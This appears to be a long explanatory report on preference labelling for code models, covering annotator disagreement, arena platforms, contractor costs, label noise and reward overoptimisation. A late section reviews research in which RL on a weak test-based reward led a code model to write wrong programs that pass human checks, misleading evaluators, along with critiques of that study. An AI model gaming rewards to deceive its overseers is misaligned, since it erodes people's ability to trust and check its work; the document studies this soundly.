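Whether an annotator's choice counts as a preference or an error can depend on the question. Mokhova and colleagues asked annotators which program they preferred, so it made sense to treat computational complexity (how fast a program's running time or memory use grows with its input) as a matter of preference. In CodePrefBench, Liu and colleagues asked developers which program was more efficient, so choosing the slower one was an error. A simple program that slows down on large inputs may be a good choice for a script that will only handle 20 files. When a labelling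 task asks only for the better answer, nobody can tell afterwards whether a vote for that program was a considered choice or a mistake.

Adding labellers helps catch missed faults, provided that they don't all miss the same one. If the problem is missing knowledge, more labellers help only if some of them have it, and a majority vote may still overrule them. If labellers differ in taste, extra votes show which taste is more common, which is useful for choosing a product's default style but doesn't make the minority wrong. A filter that removes disputed pairs doesn't distinguish between these three causes of disagreement.

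### Does running the code change the verdict?

A labeller who runs both programs doesn't have to work out in their head what each one would do. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website built for this purpose. A user types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both and shows the results side by side. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so that speed doesn't influence the vote. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had at least two rounds, a vote and some code that ran.

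Zhuo and colleagues describe two answers to a request for a photo gallery website. Both look reasonable as code, but in the browser only one displays a working grid of sharp pictures. They also cite studies going back to 1990 in which people who couldn't run programs often misjudged whether the programs were correct.

To check the votes, two experts with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 randomly chosen sessions, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, a kappa of 0.67. Zhuo and colleagues did not remove the sessions on which the experts differed, so 0.67 is a better guide to ordinary agreement about code than the filtered 0.897, although the two kappas are not the same measure. Most of the remaining disagreements arose when both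 programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently, and they reflected partly the experts' tastes and partly what each had tested.

These results also measure only agreement, because there was no independent check of who was right. Zhuo and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same programs without running them, so we can't tell from the study how many votes would have changed. Indirect evidence suggests that some would have. Zhuo and colleagues gave 15 language models the same comparisons with and without the programs' output, and 13 of them matched the human votes more often when they had it. GPT-4o's agreement with the voters rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. So the output contained information that influenced the voters and that the models had not worked out from the code.

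In *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, users vote before they can run the code. An extension for a popular code editor shows two suggested completions, one above the other, while a developer works, and accepting one counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, typically 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take the delay as a sign that users considered both suggestions, but it is far too little time to run them. But these developers were working on their own projects and knew what the code was for, which a hired labeller usually doesn't.

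The votes produced a ranking of ten models that barely correlated with rankings from three automatic benchmarks (0.10, −0.15 and −0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Chi and colleagues attribute this to the wider and more realistic range of tasks in real editors. Quick votes for code that merely looks right could also explain it, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The ranking from BigCodeArena, where people had run the code, had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks. That fits the idea that running code brings human verdicts closer to test results, but the platforms had different users, tasks and models, and correlations between such short rankings are imprecise.

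Running code probably changes people's verdicts, mainly where the result is visible. BigCodeArena suits that kind of judgement because 36% of its requests were for web design and 16% for games. In its sessions with recorded clicks and keystrokes, 72% of users spent 30 seconds or less trying out the result, which is long enough to notice an obvious fault such as a button that doesn't work.

Running the code is rarely enough to find a fault that appears only under particular conditions. Both process-lookup programs give the same output for an ordinary process number. The flawed file-opening function correctly opens any ordinary file in /safedir and refuses most files elsewhere. To see it fail, a labeller would have to create a directory called /safedir_old, or a symbolic link that leads out of /safedir, and few people would try either unless they already suspected the bug.

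## What does contracted labelling cost, and why is it hard to expand?

The CodePrefBench developers needed 23.4 minutes of combined work to judge each pair of programs. At that rate, a million comparisons would take 390,000 hours, or 195 working years of 2,000 hours each. Wages would total $6.1 million at $15.65 an hour, which is close to California's minimum wage in 2024, and $39 million at $100 an hour.

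The lower figure is unrealistic because, as Liu and colleagues point out, judging code takes experienced developers who can analyse and test it. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' summary of vacancies in late 2026, lists median rates for software and IT work on 18 platforms, from $30 an hour at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO. These are advertised rates, and people may earn less per hour once unpaid time is included.

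| Work on a million pairs | Hours | Working years | Wages at $30 an hour | Wages at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer judges each pair | 130,000 | 65 | $3.9 million | $13 million |
| Three developers judge each pair | 390,000 | 195 | $11.7 million | $39 million |
| One developer writes a 50-minute critique of each | 833,000 | 417 | $25 million | $83 million |

An AI laboratory also pays the company that finds the developers. Mercor, one of the largest of these, says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year if it pays this amount every day. bianet, a Turkish news site, puts Mercor's annualised revenue in June 2026 at roughly $2 billion. As a rough estimate, then, clients pay about $1.37 for every dollar contractors receive, which raises the $39 million to $53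 million. If the $4 million applies only to weekdays, clients pay nearly two dollars for every dollar contractors receive.

The largest laboratories could easily afford a million comparisons. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development that year. The comparisons would cost about 0.3% of that.

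But a million comparisons are too few to cover code in much detail. The grid described earlier had 40 kinds of task, 44 languages and three criteria, which makes 5,280 combinations and about 189 comparisons for each. If each combination also had to cover 100 libraries, there would be fewer than two. Getting back to 189 would take 100 million comparisons and $3.9 billion in wages. Nobody would label so evenly, but the cost still grows with the number of distinctions the labels must make, so $100 an hour is affordable only when there are few.

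### From the laboratory to the contractor

Laboratories buy much of this work from data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors, divide the work among them and sell the results. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these contractors for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese site 凤凰网 translated as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

One of them, a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, came to Mercor through another company's job advertisement. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample requests for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and lists of what made an answer ideal. Each item took hours and then went to other workers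 for review. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell her whose model she was training or why.

This secrecy protects the laboratory's plans, but it can make labels worse. When which program is better depends on how people will use it, a labeller who doesn't know what the client's users do has to guess.

The data companies describe their workers as carefully selected and well supervised. According to bianet, Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, although an acceptance rate depends as much on who applies as on how good the successful applicants are. The companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to prevent workers from cheating by using AI.

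Workers describe much less orderly projects. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. A later project was almost the same, except she also had to find requests that the model got wrong, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. A communications specialist told bianet that her client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile, the number of people on the project tripled, and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined. Others are happier, including a school social worker in Florida who told El Cronista, in *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, that 20 hours a week for Mercor earned her as much as 40 hours in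 her main job.

These accounts can't be taken as typical of code labelling, because reporters choose whom to interview and few of the people interviewed are programmers. There is less independent evidence. Research led from Utrecht University, cited by bianet, links unpredictable work on such platforms to distress and burnout, but mainly among low-paid workers doing simple tasks. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, though the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

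If the accounts are accurate, the pressure affects the labels as well as the workers. A former television writer told Dzieza that he switched off the monitoring software while reading instructions to look faster, and worked unpaid after passing the time limit. The company's records would then understate how long the work took, and a manager who relied on them would set the next limit too low.

Time limits are a particular problem when labelling code. In CodePrefBench, Liu and colleagues found that the slowest 1% of judgements took more than 26 minutes, over three times the average. A limit near the average would cut short only the harder judgements, in which a labeller has to build a test to find the fault.

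### Checking the labellers

Hiring more people adds hours in proportion, but it also adds people whose work somebody has to check.

Suppose a data company has three months to finish the million comparisons, with three judgements for each. If contractors work 15 hours a week for 13 weeks, it needs 2,000 of them, and each makes 1,500 judgements. To check their reliability, the company mixes in extra pairs whose correct answers it already knows. With 20 such pairs, a contractor who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 65% and 95%, too wide a range to separate good contractors from mediocre ones. With 100 pairs, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%. Those 100 pairs take each contractor 13 hours, or 26,000 hours in total, which adds about 7% to the work.

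If the client wants the labels in one month, the company hires 6,000 people, each of whom makes 500 judgements. Measuring each person's accuracy still takes 100 pairs, so checking now takes 78,000 hours and adds 20%. Training costs also grow, because 6,000 people have to learn the guidelines instead of 2,000. Sudden pauses make this worse if trained people leave and new ones have to be trained.

This calculation also assumes that the company has pairs with known answers in every language and subject it wants to check. It needs them in each one because a contractor who passes the checks in Python may still be poor at judging Rust. For many questions about code, the company would first have to pay an expert to produce these pairs.

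Companies add a layer of reviewers to catch bad work, but reviewers cost money and need checking too. Barber and Denain quote the founder of a company that builds training tasks, who says that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while growing. Another founder told them that this difficulty had kept his company from earning more. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories said that it was hard to find people to oversee the contractors, to keep the contractors motivated, and to make sure they weren't just using language models. These people were talking about building training tasks, but the same problems apply to labels. Their views carry some weight because they include both sellers and buyers, but 18 people are a small sample, and sellers have an interest in describing quality as scarce.

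### When the labeller is a chatbot

A contractor who is short of time can paste both programs into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If many do this, the client unknowingly gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for.

There is good evidence that some contractors use AI to do this work, but little reliable evidence on how often. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and accounts from three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted doing so and shared what looked like a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes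 anyone it catches. A Mercor spokeswoman had already acknowledged some cases in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint reprinted as *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

The best-known measurement is a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues, cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models when a task asked them to produce text. Disabling copy and paste, showing instructions as images or telling people not to use AI reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. Crowdworkers are usually non-experts hired without an interview, and writing a paragraph is a different job from choosing between two programs. The rate among professional programmers could be much lower because companies vet and monitor them, or higher because they use coding assistants all day, and neither the dismissals nor the 2023 estimate is enough to tell which.

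Contractors can also hide chatbot use particularly easily in preference labels. According to internal documents that Cox obtained, reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. A choice between answer A and answer B contains no words or punctuation, so a contractor who copies a chatbot's choice and waits a few minutes before submitting it leaves almost no evidence. Asking for a written justification gives reviewers more evidence, but a retail specialist told Dzieza that she used one chatbot to help write her prompts and another to check whether they sounded like AI. She did this after her employer had cut the time per task from 8 hours to 3.5.

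Having three people judge each pair is a weak defence. Suppose each labeller has a 30% chance of consulting the same chatbot, independently of the others, and it always gives the same verdict on a given pair. At least two of the three labels will then come from the chatbot in this share of pairs:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The chatbot's answers would determine about 22% of the majority votes, or 35% if each labeller had a 40% chance of using it. Labellers who used it would always agree with one another, so the usual agreement measures would tend to rise and the dataset would look better than it was.

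Some bad labels are deliberate. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Known-answer pairs should expose a labeller who does this all the time, but one who does it on one pair in ten is much harder to distinguish from an honest labeller who makes mistakes.

### From labels to training tasks

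Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell environments and training tasks. An example is a repository with a bug and the tests that grade each attempt to fix it. People write the task and its grader rather than judging each attempt.

In subjects without automatic tests, a language model often grades answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Dzieza reports that AI companies have paid experts billions of dollars to write such criteria. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text, though his company sells rubrics.

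Most interviewees who gave Barber and Denain a price quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter, and buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was discussing spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

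A training task can cost less than human labelling per graded attempt, but it costs more per question. If a laboratory runs 320 attempts at a task, the task's price works out at between $0.63 and $6.25 per graded attempt, compared with $39 in wages for one three-person comparison at $100 an hour. But all 320 attempts answer the same question. The $39 million that pays for comparisons on a million different questions would buy only 19,500 to 195,000 tasks. Buying tasks therefore does little for someone whose labels cover too few libraries.

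The figure of 320 attempts comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, in which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. They work for Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks. They assume that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), that a million tokens cost $15, that each training run makes 64 attempts, and that a laboratory uses the task in five runs:

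500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

If the computing costs $2,400, they argue, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model less.

The argument is reasonable, but the number is uncertain. The attempts that Erdil and colleagues had seen in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480. They reached 500,000 by assuming fivefold growth over a year. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, which overstates a laboratory's cost unless it could otherwise have sold the computing time. A laboratory can also avoid spending much on obviously broken tasks by discarding them after a few trial attempts, although a task whose tests accept bad solutions could easily go unnoticed.

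They also predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on large numbers of low-paid contractors. About halfway through that year, the usual prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were still lower. Contracting was not shrinking either. bianet reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June 2026, though some of that may have come from highly paid experts and the sale of tasks.

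As the model improves, some tasks also stop being useful and have to be replaced with harder ones. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

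Harder tasks take people longer to write. The Information, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, describes a linguistics expert who could think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, he managed one or two. If he worked 40 hours a week at $100 an hour, the wages for each usable task would have risen from $1,000–$1,333 to $2,000–$4,000. He is one person in one field, and large software projects may offer more room for difficult problems than linguistics, but the models have improved a great deal since then.

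## What does a model learn from mistaken labels?

If a labeller clicks at random, the errors mostly cancel out given enough labels. But if a labeller always misses the same bug, the reward model learns that error because it can't distinguish it from a real preference.

### Random errors

Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fraction e of all labels come out the wrong way round. A label can favour A because a careful judge would have chosen A and nothing went wrong, or because a careful judge would have chosen B and something did:

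observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If answer A would get 90% of the labels against answer B without mistakes, and 25% of labels are flipped at random, A gets 70%. The better answer stays ahead in every pair as long as the chance of a flip is below one half. But the reward model is fitted to the 70%, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the two scores are 0.85 apart instead of 2.20.

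| Error rate | Labels for A when p = 0.9 | Gap between scores | Labels needed near p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 4× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column applies to pairs on which opinion is nearly even. Errors multiply the preferred answer's lead by 1 − 2e. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. An error rate of 25% halves the lead and so requires four times the labels. When p is 0.9, the same error rate requires about nine times the labels, but such clear-cut pairs need few to begin with.

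Reward models seem to degrade gradually as more of their training labels become random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark as 80.4% with a quarter of its training labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. Accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so randomising half the labels gives an error rate of roughly 25%.

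The same formula describes an automatic check that sometimes gives the wrong result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python problems and deliberately flipped some of the test results. When they flipped the results for a whole group of attempts at once, the model's score on new problems stayed within about one point of the 89.0 it reached without errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At a 40% error rate, the score dropped substantially.

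Errors also lowered the score more when they flipped the labels of individual attempts than when they flipped all the labels in a group of attempts at the same problem. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4 with individual flips and 89.1 with group flips, against 90.0 with no errors. The training method compares attempts within a group. Flipping the whole group reverses every comparison, which on average only weakens the signal, whereas flipping single attempts distorts the comparisons. Only two training runs used individual flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

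*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on about 10,000 Python problems, with separate rates for accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report some of its results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. When the two error rates added up to 70%, the model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were rejections and 14.6 if most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. A human labeller who misses a bug accepts a wrong program, which is the kind of error that lowered the score more.

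Tolerance of mistaken labels also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a benchmark after training with 40% of questions wrongly scored, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% wrongly scored, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that labellers share

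Voting reduces random errors. If three labellers each judge 80% of pairs correctly and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. By the formula above, a project then needs 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels, instead of 2.8 times. But each pair now needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times the number needed with perfect labels. If the errors are random and new pairs are easy to generate, it is cheaper to label more pairs once each, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Voting makes more sense for a test set, where each label has to be right.

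Voting doesn't help when every labeller misses the same bug. Suppose one pair in ten contains a bug that no labeller recognises, and each labeller is right on 80% of pairs overall. The majority of three is then right on 86.9% of pairs, and most of its errors are on the pairs that every labeller gets wrong. Adding more labellers can't raise the accuracy above 90%.

In CodePrefBench, all three developers preferred the process-lookup program that passes its command through a shell. If 80% of labellers make this mistake, e is 0.8 for such pairs, and by the formula the reward model will learn to score the vulnerable program about 1.4 points higher. More labels from the same people will only make the estimate of that wrong preference more precise.

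Even a slight bias can have a large effect after training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that shifts the preference between two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score difference of only 0.12. But if the KL penalty's β is 0.1, the ideal policy makes the favoured answer exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, times as likely relative to the other. Two styles that were equally common before training would end up at 77% and 23%.

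Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. The share of problems the model solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the feature was the word "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly". A feature that earned the false reward only half the time did no such damage, because the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward it brought.

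If the same holds for human labels, the worst blind spots are in code that the policy already writes fairly often. Shell commands in Python are a plausible example. A bug that the policy almost never writes could go unrewarded for a long time, unless something else makes it more common.

An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the likely harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences about chat, are noisy. If all of this noise were random, a reward model could still learn the right ranking from enough data. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that labellers' inconsistency was biased in particular directions in two other kinds of judgement-heavy data. Removing the most inconsistent labellers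 reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgements about values, which leave more room for bias than judgements about whether a program works.

### Overoptimisation without labelling errors

A policy can get worse during training even if every label is right, because the reward model learns from a limited number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and checked the policies against the gold reward.

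They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. These formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d grows (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from about 570,000 raises d to 3.5 and reduces the gain to 1.05. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs.

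Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference to it.

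Surprisingly, they also found that the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimisation, acted like early stopping in their experiments. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Random error in the scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings this much true quality on average:

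Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the reward model's score is a real gain in quality. The noise shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the distribution shift described earlier. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

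*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's preference between answers as the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, on prompts that included code. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the achievable gain grows roughly like this:

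gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Extra labels therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by 40%, and increasing it again to 3 million would add another 9%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels.

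Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels, and the same trend fitted almost as well. The errors fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, where mistakes matter least. For evenly spread errors, combining this formula with the earlier one implies that a 25% error rate is like losing three-quarters of the labels, which would reduce the gain from 300,000 comparisons by about 6%.

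However, in these experiments the model that supplied the labels also scored the policy. If people had supplied the labels and all missed the same bug, their approval would keep rising as the bug spread. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Detecting the problem requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the labellers, and for small programs a thorough set of tests can provide one.

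### Programs that pass a ten-minute check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such tests to find out whether training can make wrong programs harder for people to catch. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model, to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. The exercises have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

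The researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.59 for this reward and 0.49 for the full set of tests, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

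Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, judged programs the model had written before and after reinforcement learning on this reward, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests, but the interface prevented them from copying the code into a chatbot. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

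The training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems where the model wrote a wrong program both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They put at least as much effort into checking the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

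Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a student wrote, whereas those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the trained model's program passed every test the student tried. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students relied more on their tests than on reading the code. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

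As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the full set of tests and had people judge 160 of the problems again. This time correctness improved, and wrong programs misled the students much less often. So most of the effect seems to have come from the incomplete check rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How far the result carries over

The experiment shows what can happen when the reward misses the same errors as the people who check the results, but the model did not learn from human labels. The reward agreed with a person about as well as another person did (a correlation of 0.59), but this doesn't prove that a reward model trained on labels would miss the same errors. Such a model might also have learned that people like readable code, and so have discouraged the tangled programs. Part of the result is unsurprising, because training rewarded programs for passing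 simple tests and the students checked them with simple tests.

The statistical evidence is modest. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The students were also short of time, using more than nine of their ten minutes on average. This is longer than CodePrefBench's developers spent on a correctness pair, although the APPS problems are harder. Professional labellers under a strict time limit might do no better.

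Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code behind the experiments cut off the text of roughly a third of the programming problems, so the model received only part of each. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The model might have written dense code to fit that limit, which would make its programs harder to read whatever the reward was.

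Chandna and colleagues found worse problems in a companion experiment on questions about long stories. The code had shortened the stories so much that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model received none of the story text. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They did not repeat the programming training or any of the human judging.

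The critics say in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-off text explained most of the programming effect. The control supports them because it probably used the same limits. If it did, the limits alone can't explain why wrong programs misled people so much more after training on two tests than after training on all of them. Wen's team replied there that such cut-offs are common in popular training software, and stood by their conclusion.

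The corrected story experiment suggests that the effect depends on how well the model can do the task. When the model had enough information to answer correctly, giving correct answers was a good way to earn reward. A code model stronger than DeepSeek-Coder-7B could solve more of the APPS problems, so it would have less to gain from programs that only pass the simple tests. But developers also give stronger models harder work, such as changes to large projects, where ten minutes of checking covers a smaller part of what could go wrong.

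Unreliable comparisons can also fail to teach the model anything. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) imitated supervisors who can't fully judge the work by collecting worked examples and comparisons from small language models and from people with limited time. Training on the flawed examples still helped somewhat, but adding DPO on the flawed comparisons did not improve the model further. They got better results in mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following when they used the comparisons to improve the examples instead.

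## How do models replace people as judges of code, and what do they get wrong?

A language model can compare two programs in seconds, while a developer needs minutes, so laboratories started using models to produce preference labels soon after RLHF became common. In 2022, Anthropic made a chatbot less harmful using a model that chose between answers according to written principles. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested the substitution more directly by training one summarising model on human preferences and another on a language model's. People preferred each to a model trained only on example summaries about 70% of the time, and had no clear preference between the two.

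Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labels with labels from a model. These have the same form and go into the same training formulas. But programs are harder to judge than summaries, because a program can read well and still fail.

### A model that grades 40,000 answers

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge code. It divided 10,000 programming requests equally among five criteria: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. GPT-3.5 Turbo then read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on the assigned criterion and explained the score. For a ternary search in Python, it gave GPT-4's answer a 5 for readability because the comments explained every stage, and another model's answer a 2 because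 the comments were sparse. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request formed a preference pair.

They used the pairs to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO. They first trained some versions on about 96,000 worked answers written by GPT-4. A judge scored each version's answers to 500 held-back requests on a scale of 1 to 10, using an answer from GPT-4 as a reference. The last column below shows the share of problems each version solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a benchmark with thorough tests.

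| Further training | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| Worked answers | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| Preference labels | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| Worked answers, then labels | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Training the model on GPT-3.5's preference labels, after training it on worked answers, raised its score by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge but by only 0.01 when GPT-4 was. The model also solved 8.9 percentage points fewer problems. Weyssow and colleagues call this reduction slight and correctly point out that the model still did better than at the start, but most of that improvement came from the worked answers. None of the five labelling criteria was correctness, so training on the labels did not reward working programs.

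When Weyssow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate solutions to HumanEval+ problems, GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to solutions that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished them from those that failed. Yet GPT-3.5 agreed better with people. Its kappa with two of the researchers was 0.83 and 0.91 on readability, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for GPT-4. Anyone choosing a judge by its agreement with people would therefore have picked GPT-3.5, despite its weakness at judging correctness. The agreement figures are rough, because the comparison used only 20 answers per criterion and counted ratings two points apart as agreement.

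### Building pairs with a known winner

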